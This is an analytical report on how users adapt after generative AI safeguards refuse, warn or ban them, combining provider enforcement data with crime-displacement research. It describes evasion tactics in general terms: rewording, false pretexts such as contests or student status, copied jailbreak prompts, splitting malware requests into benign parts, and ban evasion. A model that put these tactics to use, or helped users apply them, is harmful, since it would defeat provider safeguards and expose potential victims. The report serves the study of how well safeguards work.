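# How users of generative AI adapt after safeguards catch them

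## What happens when a generative AI service catches a user?

Generative AI services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text, produce images or carry out tasks at a user's request. Their providers publish rules that forbid uses such as threats, fraud, weapons development and the sexualisation of children, and back these rules with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects forbidden use, from a model's trained refusals to the closing of an account. Enforcement is what the provider does once it detects a violation. It may block the request, warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or refer the case to the police.

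A user is caught when a safeguard detects an attempt at forbidden use and the user can tell, because of a refusal, a warning or lost access. Users who don't know they were detected have no reason to change their behaviour. Of those who do know, some give up the forbidden activity, which criminologists call desistance. Others reword the request, open a new account after a ban (ban evasion), move to another company's model, or download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run outside its developer's monitoring. These other responses are all kinds of displacement, meaning that the activity shifts to another time, method, target, place or kind of offence because a safeguard blocked the original attempt.

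Which of these responses users choose matters a lot for judging safeguards. A provider that counts fewer violations this month than last may have prevented harm, but it may also be observing a smaller share of the harmful use.

### From refusal to referral

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how OpenAI handles users who bring up violence in ChatGPT. The process begins with the model, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The model is still meant to answer factual, historical and preventive questions, leaving out operational detail where necessary. A safeguard can therefore act without a visible refusal, and a student who asks about a past attack may get a useful answer without noticing that something was left out. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened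 this safeguard at the end of October, and that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking.

Separate programs also check the exchange. A classifier scores text or images for likely violations, and because it works independently of the model, it can block a reply the model would have given. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check prompts, replies and uploads, and when they flag something, the user usually gets a warning that the content may break the rules or the reply is blocked. Hash matching compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it misses new material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* covers the company's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that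 collects reports of child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of these reports came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material.

When a tool flags an account or a conversation, trained staff at OpenAI review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They do this because a message that seems harmless alone can be worrying as part of a pattern, and because automated systems pick up signals without fully capturing intent. The reviewer may find a violation, pass the case up for closer review or dismiss it.

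OpenAI sends some warnings without a reviewer. In its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, the company described a system that automatically tracks each account's history of violations and messages users about possible termination. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may cut access to the service concerned or close the whole account. The company said the system was meant to provide "notice and education" at scale and allow timely action against people who persist.

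Repeated violations bring heavier penalties. OpenAI's current help page about account restrictions describes a warning, which leaves the account open, a temporary safety suspension, and permanent closure. The company may close an account if violations continue after a warning, or if the user doesn't resolve the problem by the deadline in the warning. Trying to bypass safeguards is also grounds for a warning, so a user who responds to being caught by looking for a way around them can commit a second violation.

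OpenAI has recently described the intermediate steps for two subjects. If a chat shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end it, and several such endings may lead OpenAI to pause the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced interventions for sexual material about children that interrupt the behaviour and point people toward help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT first shows a warning that explains the consequences, then OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may bring longer restrictions and eventually account closure or a report to the authorities. The new warning concerns attempts to find such material, and this response looks gentler than the ban and report to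 NCMEC that OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) set out for anyone who tried to generate or upload it.

OpenAI doesn't have to start with the mildest penalty. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, it weighs severity as well as past violations, and it aims to revoke access immediately for an offence it considers bannable. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Both depend on account linking, which means inferring that two accounts belong to the same person or group. The user can appeal.

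Most enforcement involves only OpenAI and the user, and referral to the police is a rare last step. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess it against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The criteria are flexible because a person planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without those details, the total can't show whether the threshold for referral has changed.

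### What the user learns

Each step leaves the user with a different amount of information.

| Step | What the user sees | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, at once | This request, in this conversation, crossed a line |
| Classifier | A blocked reply or an on-screen notice | An automated check found a possible violation |
| Human review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Warning | A message about possible consequences | The provider is keeping a record; perhaps which rule applies |
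| Suspension | Lost access for a time | The subject that caused it, and that worse may follow |
| Ban | Lost access and a notice | Some past activity broke the rules; perhaps which rule |
| Police referral | Usually nothing from the provider | Nothing, until the police act |

Notices vary in how much they explain. OpenAI tells users to look in the notification for the reason and next steps, but its moderation policy says only that it "may" supply details and reasons. Complaints on OpenAI's community forum suggest that some users learn little, though these come from people who say they did nothing wrong. *Account Deactivated* describes an email received in July 2026 that cited activity OpenAI's policies did not permit and gave no further detail. In *Open AI account blocked without clear reason*, another user compared the experience to being accused of breaking a law without being told which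 one. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a third user was told which rule was at issue but not what had triggered the ban. This user had built a bot to moderate chats, and suspected that its instructions for deleting forbidden content had been mistaken for the content itself.

How much a user can learn before a second attempt depends on how the service responded to the first. After a refusal, the user knows within seconds which message failed and can compare it with the next one. After a ban, the cause could lie anywhere in weeks of use. Mild measures therefore reveal the most usable information about a safeguard while barely penalizing the user, whereas severe measures carry a heavy penalty and reveal little. A provider can limit what users learn from mild measures by withholding feedback, though this also hurts users who made an honest mistake.

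After catching a user, the provider has a record of the account, which may change how the service answers. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT will respond more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. A user who tries again and gets a more guarded answer may attribute it to the wording of the new prompt, even though their earlier chats caused it.

Selection also skews the data, because anyone who stops after one refusal drops out of it. The people who remain are, on average, more persistent or more convinced that they did nothing wrong. The rate of repeated violations among second attempts could therefore be high even if most first-time violators had stopped.

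### Who gets caught

Curious users want to know where the limits are. They may ask for something because it is forbidden, with no plan to use the answer. They have little at stake, so a warning that they could lose a useful account should stop most of them. OpenAI's talk of education fits this group best. A refusal alone is less certain to work, because some of them find testing the limits interesting precisely when they are refused.

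Legitimate users whom a safeguard blocks by mistake are false positives. They might be a novelist, a nurse or someone building a moderation bot, and they have good reason to try again because they still have a task to finish. Many will rephrase the request and add context, some will appeal, and some will switch to a competitor. Honest rephrasing can be hard for a monitoring system to distinguish from evasion, so a service that treats every reworded request as a sign of bad intent will penalize legitimate users for clarifying what they need.

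Many users are in distress, and "violation" is a poor word for what they do. In October 2025, ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, or some 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the company aims to answer them carefully and offer crisis resources. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) and OpenAI's own statement report that in 2025 the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, but sent threats against others to human reviewers. Deterrence assumes that users weigh the consequences of what they do. A person in crisis may instead take a refusal or a closed chat as another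 rejection and stop talking, in which case a fall in flagged conversations would be a bad sign.

Determined individuals will accept trouble to get a particular result. OpenAI reported in 2025 that some people it had banned for illegal activity tried to return through new accounts, and that an investigations team watches for them. A ban delays such people and makes them work harder. Whether it stops them depends on how strong their motive is and how easily they can find another route.

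Unlike determined individuals, organised groups have staff, money and often many accounts at once. Losing an account is an operating cost for them, and one member's experience of a block can inform the rest. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI has banned accounts tied to a group of Russian operators who had set up a sham research institute in Latin America, and to a group of Iranian operators who got nearly 100 articles published under the names of invented journalists. Providers investigate such groups as a whole. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a routine in which the company detects and investigates the activity and, where the evidence allows, works out who is behind it. Anthropic then bans the accounts, improves its safeguards using the findings and, when relevant, shares the findings with governments and other partners.

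The categories overlap, and a provider rarely knows which one a user belongs to. A bored teenager and a committed offender can send the same first prohibited request. Their later behavior is often better evidence, and one argument for graduated penalties is that a warning lets the provider see some of that behavior before it decides. The argument is much weaker where the first violation could already do serious harm.

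### How many accounts, and how many successful appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts every six months. The figures below come from its current *System Trust and Reporting* page, as it stood in January 2026, and from the February and August 2025 editions.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
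| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Appeals rose at about the same rate, staying at roughly 3.5% of bans. Successful appeals grew much faster, from 1,700 to 42,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have made proportionately more mistakes as bans increased, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse decisions. The totals are consistent with either explanation. The success rate isn't a false positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers may reject appeals that deserved to succeed.

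Some bans don't concern harmful requests, because Anthropic also bans accounts that breach its terms of service or were registered from a country it doesn't serve. It doesn't publish how many bans fall under each ground. The two older editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the two newer ones add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so the figures may not be comparable across editions. The wording changed before the jump in 2026, so it can't explain that jump.

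All of these figures count accounts rather than people. Someone who loses five accounts appears five times. A group that registers accounts in bulk could appear thousands of times, and a single business account may stand for many users. If a provider gets better at finding the new accounts of people it has already banned, its total goes up even though nobody new has misused the service.

OpenAI's figures are even harder to convert into a number of people. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026 but gives no total for banned accounts. The company's European filings count actions, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions. OpenAI also files warnings under "suspension", so that column overstates how many users lost access. OpenAI plans to publish its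 first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027, with data for the second half of 2026.

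## What does research on crime displacement say about people who are stopped once?

Criminologists have studied for decades what offenders do when they are prevented from committing a crime. Much of this research addresses the objection that practical prevention measures, such as better locks or cameras in a car park, only send thieves elsewhere. POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide for police analysts, calls people who assume this "displacement doomsters".

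The objection draws on a "hydraulic" view of crime, in which offenders have almost no choice but to offend, so blocking one opportunity pushes them into another. According to the criminologist Geoffrey Barnes, people who hold this view believe that displacement is inevitable and always bad, because crime doesn't fall overall. By the same reasoning, most AI safeguards would be pointless. The evidence from crime mostly contradicts this view, although some of that evidence depends on features of streets that software lacks.

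### Five ways to carry on

In *Displacement*, a review of 55 published studies, Hesseling credits the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with the standard list of five kinds of displacement. The crime examples in the table come from that review.

| What changes | Example from crime | Counterpart in AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | After Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, a larger share of crime happened in the afternoon | A suspended user waits for access to return and asks again |
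| Method | Robbers facing new security screens in post offices made more threats with firearms | A user rewords a refused request |
| Target | Thieves took older cars when new ones had steering locks | A fraudster turns to a different group of victims |
| Place | Some thefts and robberies moved to London Underground stations without cameras | A user takes the request to another service |
| Kind of offence | Vehicle thefts rose on a housing estate after its flats got better locks | A user who can't get help with malware asks for scam messages |

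Ban evasion fits the list awkwardly, though it is closer to a change of method than of place.

Offenders can also make several changes at once. Hesseling gives the example of a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood, changes tactics and works at a different hour. A banned chatbot user might wait a week, switch to a competing chatbot and word the request more carefully. Researchers who look for only one of these changes will underestimate displacement.

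Later criminologists added a sixth possibility, that a new offender takes up the opportunity. The British research centre CREST cites the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened security. Similarly, a seller of fake reviews who is banned from an AI service might give up, but the harm would continue if a rival took over the customers.

### Why some offenders switch and others stop

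*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) offers the main alternative to the hydraulic view. It treats offending as a series of choices, shaped by what each offence offers the offender. Its term for these features is "choice-structuring properties", and they include the likely payoff, the skill and effort required, and the risk of arrest. An offender who can't commit one offence will switch to another only if it offers a similar mix. For example, someone who steals unlocked bicycles for pocket money won't start robbing banks once the bicycles are locked.

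Hesseling's review contains several cases that fit. From 1971, every new car made in or imported to England had to have a steering lock. The proportion of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to older cars almost doubled. An older car gave a thief much the same reward for less effort. In Germany, motorcycle thefts began to fall in 1980, when the authorities started fining people who rode without a helmet, which made thieves without helmets easier to notice. Car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts fell markedly. A bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle, and stealing a car takes different skills.

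Offenders may also switch to a method that works less well for them. Robberies at London post offices fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985 after 1,300 branches installed screens between cashiers and customers. Failed attempts increased because robbers found it harder to frighten staff through a screen. The screens prevented most of the robberies even though robbers changed their method, but the new method, threatening staff with a firearm, may be more dangerous to staff than the old one.

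The criminologist John Eck argued that displacement also becomes less likely as the alternative becomes less familiar. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day, which meant one less burglary but not that they had stopped offending for good.

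The theory's weakness is that it explains results more easily than it predicts them. A researcher can explain either outcome by calling the alternatives similar if offenders switched and different if they didn't. Few studies have measured the properties first, predicted how much displacement would follow, and then checked. Like deterrence theory, it also assumes that people weigh their options.

### How often researchers find displacement

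*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding without changing the offender's character. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests for it. Diffusion of benefits, where offending also falls in places or at times that the measure didn't cover, appeared in 27%. These are percentages of tests, not of prevented crimes. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

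In 2011, Bowers and colleagues reviewed evaluations of policing, including patrols, crackdowns and projects aimed at particular local problems. Sixteen evaluations had enough data to compare crime in the policed area and its surroundings with crime in a control area. Crime fell on average, and the surrounding areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. The benefits spread most clearly when police had analysed a specific problem and designed a response to it. Narrow crackdowns carried a greater risk of displacement.

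Most of these studies covered small areas, so offenders may have moved further away than the researchers looked. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), by Telep and colleagues, reviewed 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, none of them randomised, and could combine the results of 20. Crime fell significantly where the authorities had intervened, and there was no significant displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits overall.

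A later CREST review of studies published up to March 2021 was less reassuring. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, or 55%, and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33. Part of the difference from Guerette and Bowers may be that CREST counted whole studies instead of separate tests, so a study that found displacement in one of five tests would count as positive. Researchers may also have been more likely to measure diffusion where they already suspected it. Both reviews support the claim that displacement is avoidable, but neither gives a rate that could predict a new measure's effect.

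Interviews help explain the averages. A 2006 study of Jersey City by Weisburd and colleagues combined street observation with interviews of people involved in prostitution and drug dealing. According to Ratcliffe and Breen's summary in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, the people interviewed tended to resist starting again elsewhere, and some feared areas that other offenders controlled. Disorder fell significantly both in the target areas and around them. Prostitution and drug crime showed similar patterns, although the drug trends weren't statistically significant.

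Offenders' perceptions can also explain why benefits spread. Ratcliffe and Breen distinguish deterrence, in which people think they are more likely to get caught, from discouragement, in which they think the offence will take more effort. Neither belief has to be accurate to have this effect. In 1965, New York more than doubled its subway police and put officers on every train and in every station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Hesseling reports that robberies fell sharply during the day as well as at night. After about eight months, robberies began to rise again, much faster in the daytime. Robbers may have worked out when the extra officers were on duty.

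### Measuring how much moved

A count of tests can't show how much of a gain displacement cancelled. For that, Bowers and Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003. An evaluator chooses a target area A, where the measure applies, a neighbouring area B, where offenders are most likely to go, and a control area C, which reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the formula is:

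**(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)**

Suppose offences in the target area fall from 100 to 60, offences in the neighbouring area rise from 50 to 60, and the control area stays at 200. The top of the fraction is 60/200 − 50/200, or 0.05. The bottom is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.20. Dividing gives −0.25, so a quarter of the gain was displaced. The target area had 40 fewer offences and the neighbouring area had 10 more, so the measure prevented 30 overall.

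A value of zero means no displacement or diffusion, and −1 means displacement cancelled the whole gain. A value below −1 means the intervention did more harm than good, and a positive value means the neighbouring area benefited too. These interpretations hold only if offending fell in the target area relative to the control area, so Ratcliffe and Breen report that change alongside the quotient.

The control area can change the result. If offences there had risen from 200 to 240 in the same example, the neighbouring area's rise from 50 to 60 would have matched the general trend, and the quotient would have been zero. An evaluator without a control area would have wrongly blamed the measure for the neighbouring area's rise.

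Choosing the neighbouring area takes judgement, because one that is too large includes unrelated crime and one that is too small misses crime that moved. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a circle of fixed width around the target, since a river, a busy road or the edge of a gang's territory may stop offenders from crossing. They tested the method on extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, and found a marked fall in crime in the target area and some benefit in the zone around it.

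The quotient also gives every offence equal weight. If ten shop thefts replaced ten burglaries, that would count as full displacement, even though most people would prefer the thefts. Criminologists call displacement "benign" when offenders move to something less serious and "malign" when the result is worse than before.

### A case with little displacement and a case with a lot

The best-known evidence against the hydraulic view concerns suicide, which criminologists have studied because it is deeply motivated. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain gradually removed carbon monoxide from household gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to rise in most other European countries.

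Gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963, or roughly 2,300, and for almost none by 1975. Suicides by all other methods rose from about 3,400 to no more than 3,700. Even if that whole increase came from people switching methods, about seven in eight of the gas suicides were not replaced. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, had already shown that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content dropped, which makes a coincidence less likely.

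*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. It calculated that the rate of suicide by other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales, more than the simple totals suggest. In the Netherlands, gas suicides nearly disappeared, but the overall suicide rate rose by 31%.

But a rising total doesn't prove substitution. In Belgium the overall rate rose by about 5.3 per 100,000 people, while gas suicides fell by only 0.6, so displacement could explain at most about a ninth of the rise. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether a similar upward trend had hidden the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands. According to Hesseling, they found the same effect there, though it influenced the total less. Lim and colleagues concluded that changes in other methods followed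 historical trends and weren't associated with the restrictions. The exact amount of substitution remains uncertain, but the British fall is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of suicides in which only the method changes.

Clarke and Mayhew's explanation fits choice-structuring theory. Household gas was readily available to people in a crisis, and they found the alternatives harder or more repugnant. Many suicide attempts are also impulsive, so an obstacle can give a crisis time to pass.

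Card fraud, by contrast, shifted toward remote purchases after Britain introduced chip and PIN in 2005. The chip made a card harder to copy, and the PIN made a stolen card harder to use in a shop. Neither protected purchases in which the buyer only gave the card's details by phone or online. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2006) reported industry figures showing that total card fraud fell by 13% in the first year, while fraud by internet, phone and mail rose by 21%.

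The longer record uses figures from the trade publication Electronic Payments International for 2004 and 2008, and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for later years.

| Losses on UK cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | £150.8m | £328.4m | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Counterfeit card | £129.7m | £169.8m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Lost or stolen card | £114.4m | £54.1m | £96.3m | £109.8m |

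Remote fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but displacement can't explain all of the increase. Losses on lost and stolen cards fell by £60 million, while remote losses rose by £178 million. Counterfeit losses dipped early but ended the period higher than they began, so a shift away from counterfeiting can't explain the difference. Internet shopping was growing, and fraud would have grown with it. The counterfeit figures also suggest that some fraud moved abroad, where criminals could still use copied cards. UK Finance says these cards are typically used in countries that haven't yet adopted chip and PIN. Counterfeit fraud shrank as more countries adopted the system.

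The same pattern appeared in the United States. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Treating remote purchases as the neighbouring area, with no adjustment for the trend, gives a quotient of about −1.5, which would mean that chip cards did more harm than good. But there was no control group to show how much remote fraud would have grown anyway. Fraud also barely changed as a share of card spending.

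The British safeguards look better over a longer period. King (2019), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, noted that card fraud losses rose by 55% from 2010 to 2017 while the fraud rate stayed at roughly 6p to 8p per £100 spent. UK Finance's figures show that the rate fell from 8.4p in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. The average remote fraud shrank from £300 to £132 over those years, so criminals needed more than twice as many frauds to take almost the same total. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and other checks for the smaller losses, and says criminals now trick customers into handing over the codes.

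### From streets to software

Most displacement research measures movement to nearby streets. Distance, unfamiliar ground and other offenders can all discourage such a move, but a chatbot user faces few of these obstacles. Switching to another service can take minutes, and the user's skills carry over, much as they do after an online community bans its members or police close an illegal market. The low rates of displacement between neighbourhoods are therefore weak evidence that AI users won't switch services.

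The kinds of displacement that look most like AI use are also the least studied. Guerette and Bowers found that only 5% of tests were for changes of time and 14% for changes of target. Displacement appeared in 36% and 33% of those tests, compared with 23% of tests for changes of place. The higher rates may partly reflect researchers testing for changes of time and target mainly where they expected to find them. Evaluations of changes in method were too weak to support a reliable estimate. That gap matters for AI because rewording a request is a change in method that takes seconds.

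Cornish and Clarke's argument also applies to software because it concerns how good the substitute is, regardless of how far away it is. A user who only wanted to see whether a particular chatbot would break its rules gains little from trying another one. A novelist with a chapter to finish, or a fraudster who needs a convincing email, can get nearly the same reward from any competent model. The theory therefore predicts more displacement when many models can do the forbidden task than when few can.

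The gas and card cases suggest that displacement also depends on how much a measure covers. Britain changed the gas supply to every home, whereas chip and PIN protected purchases in shops but not remote ones. Steering locks protected new cars but not older ones. A safeguard on one AI service is more like chip and PIN or steering locks than the gas change, because the user can still reach models without it. Partial coverage doesn't always lead to displacement, though. When part of New Jersey got technology that let people identify callers, complaints about nuisance calls fell by at least 25% there, and Hesseling reports no sign that obscene calls moved to areas without it.

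The finding that some people stop at an obstacle probably also applies to AI users, but less strongly. It should hold best for users acting on impulse, since even a few minutes of trouble may be enough to stop them. The gas case is not evidence that a determined AI user will give up, because trying another model is neither difficult nor repugnant in the way the alternatives to gas were.

Diffusion of benefits could occur if a warning about one subject makes a user wary of others. But this depends on the user overestimating how much the provider can detect, and AI users can correct that mistake quickly. They can test what gets caught by rewording a request, at least until the service starts to impose heavier penalties, whereas subway robbers had to risk arrest to learn where the police weren't looking.

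Evaluators can apply the quotient to AI only if someone can count offences outside the service that introduced the safeguard. In the worked example, suppose the other 30 offences had also moved, but to a place where nobody counted them. The true quotient would be −1, but the evaluator would still calculate −0.25. An AI provider faces this problem whenever its users leave for services whose records it can't see.

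A similar error can arise even if no one leaves the service. Suppose 40 of a service's 100 violations become undetectable because users reword them. The count falls to 60, just as it would if those users had stopped. If nothing changes elsewhere, the quotient is zero, which would wrongly indicate that the safeguard displaced nothing.

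## What do users do after a refusal or a blocked prompt?

Users can keep using their accounts after a refusal or a blocked prompt. They can give up, reword the request, add a reason for it, ask for harmless-looking parts of it, or switch to another language or medium. Nobody appears to have published what share of refused users try again, or for how many turns they persist. The evidence consists of individual cases, large collections of chat logs analysed for other purposes, and experiments with paid or simulated users.

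### Giving up, rewording and supplying a reason

Giving up is hard to interpret because the abandoned session doesn't show what the user does next. According to Computer Weekly's report on Google's findings from early 2025, a state-backed hacking group asked Google's chatbot Gemini for code to help overload websites and abandoned the session after Gemini declined. The hackers may have dropped the idea, written the code themselves or asked another chatbot.

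Users who reword a request often borrow the new wording. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, found that many jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, were exact copies of ones circulating online. In its January report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) said that state-backed users of Gemini had tried basic measures and publicly available jailbreak prompts, without success, and that it had seen no original or persistent attempts.

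Later that year, Google found a user who did succeed. *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, a post by the Google executive Sandra Joyce, describes how Gemini refused a request, then helped when the user presented it as an exercise for a contest. The user relied on the same pretext for weeks. The November 2025 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group also mentions users who posed as students or security researchers.

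Once a user finds a pretext that works, the refusals stop. A log of the weeks after that would contain forbidden requests but no retries, so even an accurate count of retries would miss some of the users who had learned the most.

Some users who want nothing forbidden also reword their prompts or leave after a refusal. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. When ChatGPT refused a harmless request, some students rewrote it and others left. Students who often had to revise their prompts were more likely to stop using ChatGPT, whereas an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. The sample is too small to give a general retry rate, and the students mostly wanted help with studying and job applications.

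Switching language or medium is the least documented response. A user might repeat a request in another language or ask for a picture after the model refuses to write a description. The published log studies don't report how often this happens after a refusal.

### What the conversation logs measure

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is the largest study of jailbreak attempts in real conversations. It covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, including WildChat and logs from public hacking events. Software scored each message for toxicity. A conversation counted as an unsuccessful attempt if only the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if both sides were.

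By this definition, there were 73,941 unsuccessful and 36,288 successful attempts, together about 5% of all conversations. The larger number is not a count of refusals. If a model replies politely to an insult, the conversation counts as an unsuccessful attempt even though the model refused nothing. A courteous request for dangerous instructions, however, counts as a normal conversation. Creo and colleagues judged conversations by their content because intent is difficult to measure in logs.

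They then asked whether the attempts were more complex than ordinary chat, using a sample of 103,981 conversations and measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. The differences were tiny, averaging 0.016 on a scale where 0 means two groups overlap completely and 1 or −1 means they don't overlap at all. Only three of the 36 comparisons passed the 0.15 threshold for a small effect. The largest difference, at 0.20, was that successful attempts used more words than normal conversations.

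Attempts didn't grow more complex over time either. In the WildChat data, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly stable. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. They argue that there is a practical limit to how elaborate human jailbreaks become, contrary to the common view of an endless arms race.

The finding is good evidence about the typical attempt but much weaker evidence about what one person does after a refusal, because the study compares groups of conversations and doesn't follow a user from one attempt to the next. If experienced users became more sophisticated while newcomers kept arriving with simple prompts, the average could stay flat. The toxicity score would also miss users who adapt successfully by learning to ask in calm, neutral language, because the method would classify their conversations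 as "normal".

Other log studies have similar gaps:

| Study | Data | What it found | Why it gives no retry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | About 1 million ChatGPT conversations | At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages; both flagged only 3.73% | It counts toxic messages, whether or not a refusal came first |
| Creo and colleagues | 2.2 million conversations | Attempts were about as complex as normal chat | It doesn't link successive attempts |

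The two WildChat figures show that the number of messages counted as toxic depends heavily on the classifier. A researcher who required both classifiers to agree would find only about a third as many.

Searching the logs for phrases like "I cannot" would pick up many users whom no safeguard had stopped, because models also refuse when they can't do what was asked. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found explicit refusals in 138 (30.7%) of 450 labelled programming conversations from WildChat, a sample that over-represented refusals. Most of the refusals concerned something the model couldn't do.

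*ShareChat* (2025) covers more services than earlier collections, with 142,808 conversations that users chose to share from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users decided to share them only afterwards, so they weren't performing for researchers while they typed. But they may be more likely to share a funny failure or an impressive jailbreak than an ordinary second attempt.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warned that findings from WildChat may not hold for the average chatbot user. It also found that individual users' habits persisted. This might suggest that few people change their approach after a setback, but the study examined everyday use, not refusals.

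To measure how often users retry after a refusal, a researcher would have to identify refusals caused by a safeguard, judge whether the next message had the same goal, and follow the user into any new conversation. Studies of WildChat can only approximate the last step by treating each hashed IP address as one person, which merges people who share an address and loses track of people whose address changes. Providers can follow users much more reliably through account records, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a retry rate.

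### Asking for parts that are harmless alone

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. After ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, the developer mostly asked for "building-block code", which is harmless alone and can have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer probably assembled these components into malware elsewhere, though it couldn't verify anything that happened outside its service.

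OpenAI could tell that this was more than idle testing because the developer kept returning to the same code across conversations. The company also saw people connected with the accounts posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. It closed all the accounts and shared its findings with other companies.

The refusals worked in a narrow sense, since ChatGPT never provided a finished malicious program on request. The developer therefore had to know which components to ask for and how to combine them, and OpenAI noted that many of the prompts required detailed knowledge of Windows. A beginner might have got stuck, but for a capable programmer the refusals changed the method and added some work, much as screens in post offices pushed robbers towards a harder method.

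OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the developer capabilities that weren't already available from public sources. That is the company's assessment of its own product, and it leaves out the time the developer may have saved, which can matter a lot to a criminal even when every component is available elsewhere. In the same report, OpenAI says that a separate group, working in Chinese, seemed to use ChatGPT mainly to make its existing work more efficient.

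Users can get around a refusal by splitting a task into parts, because the model responds to each request separately and each part may be acceptable on its own. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone", with examples including translating a text, modifying code and building a website. Detecting the larger task depends on monitors that analyse messages together over time.

A user can also spread the parts across accounts. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts, each seeming to specialise in one kind of technical task. The company didn't say that refusals had prompted this arrangement, and it could reflect a division of labour. Either way, anyone reviewing a single account would have seen only part of the work.

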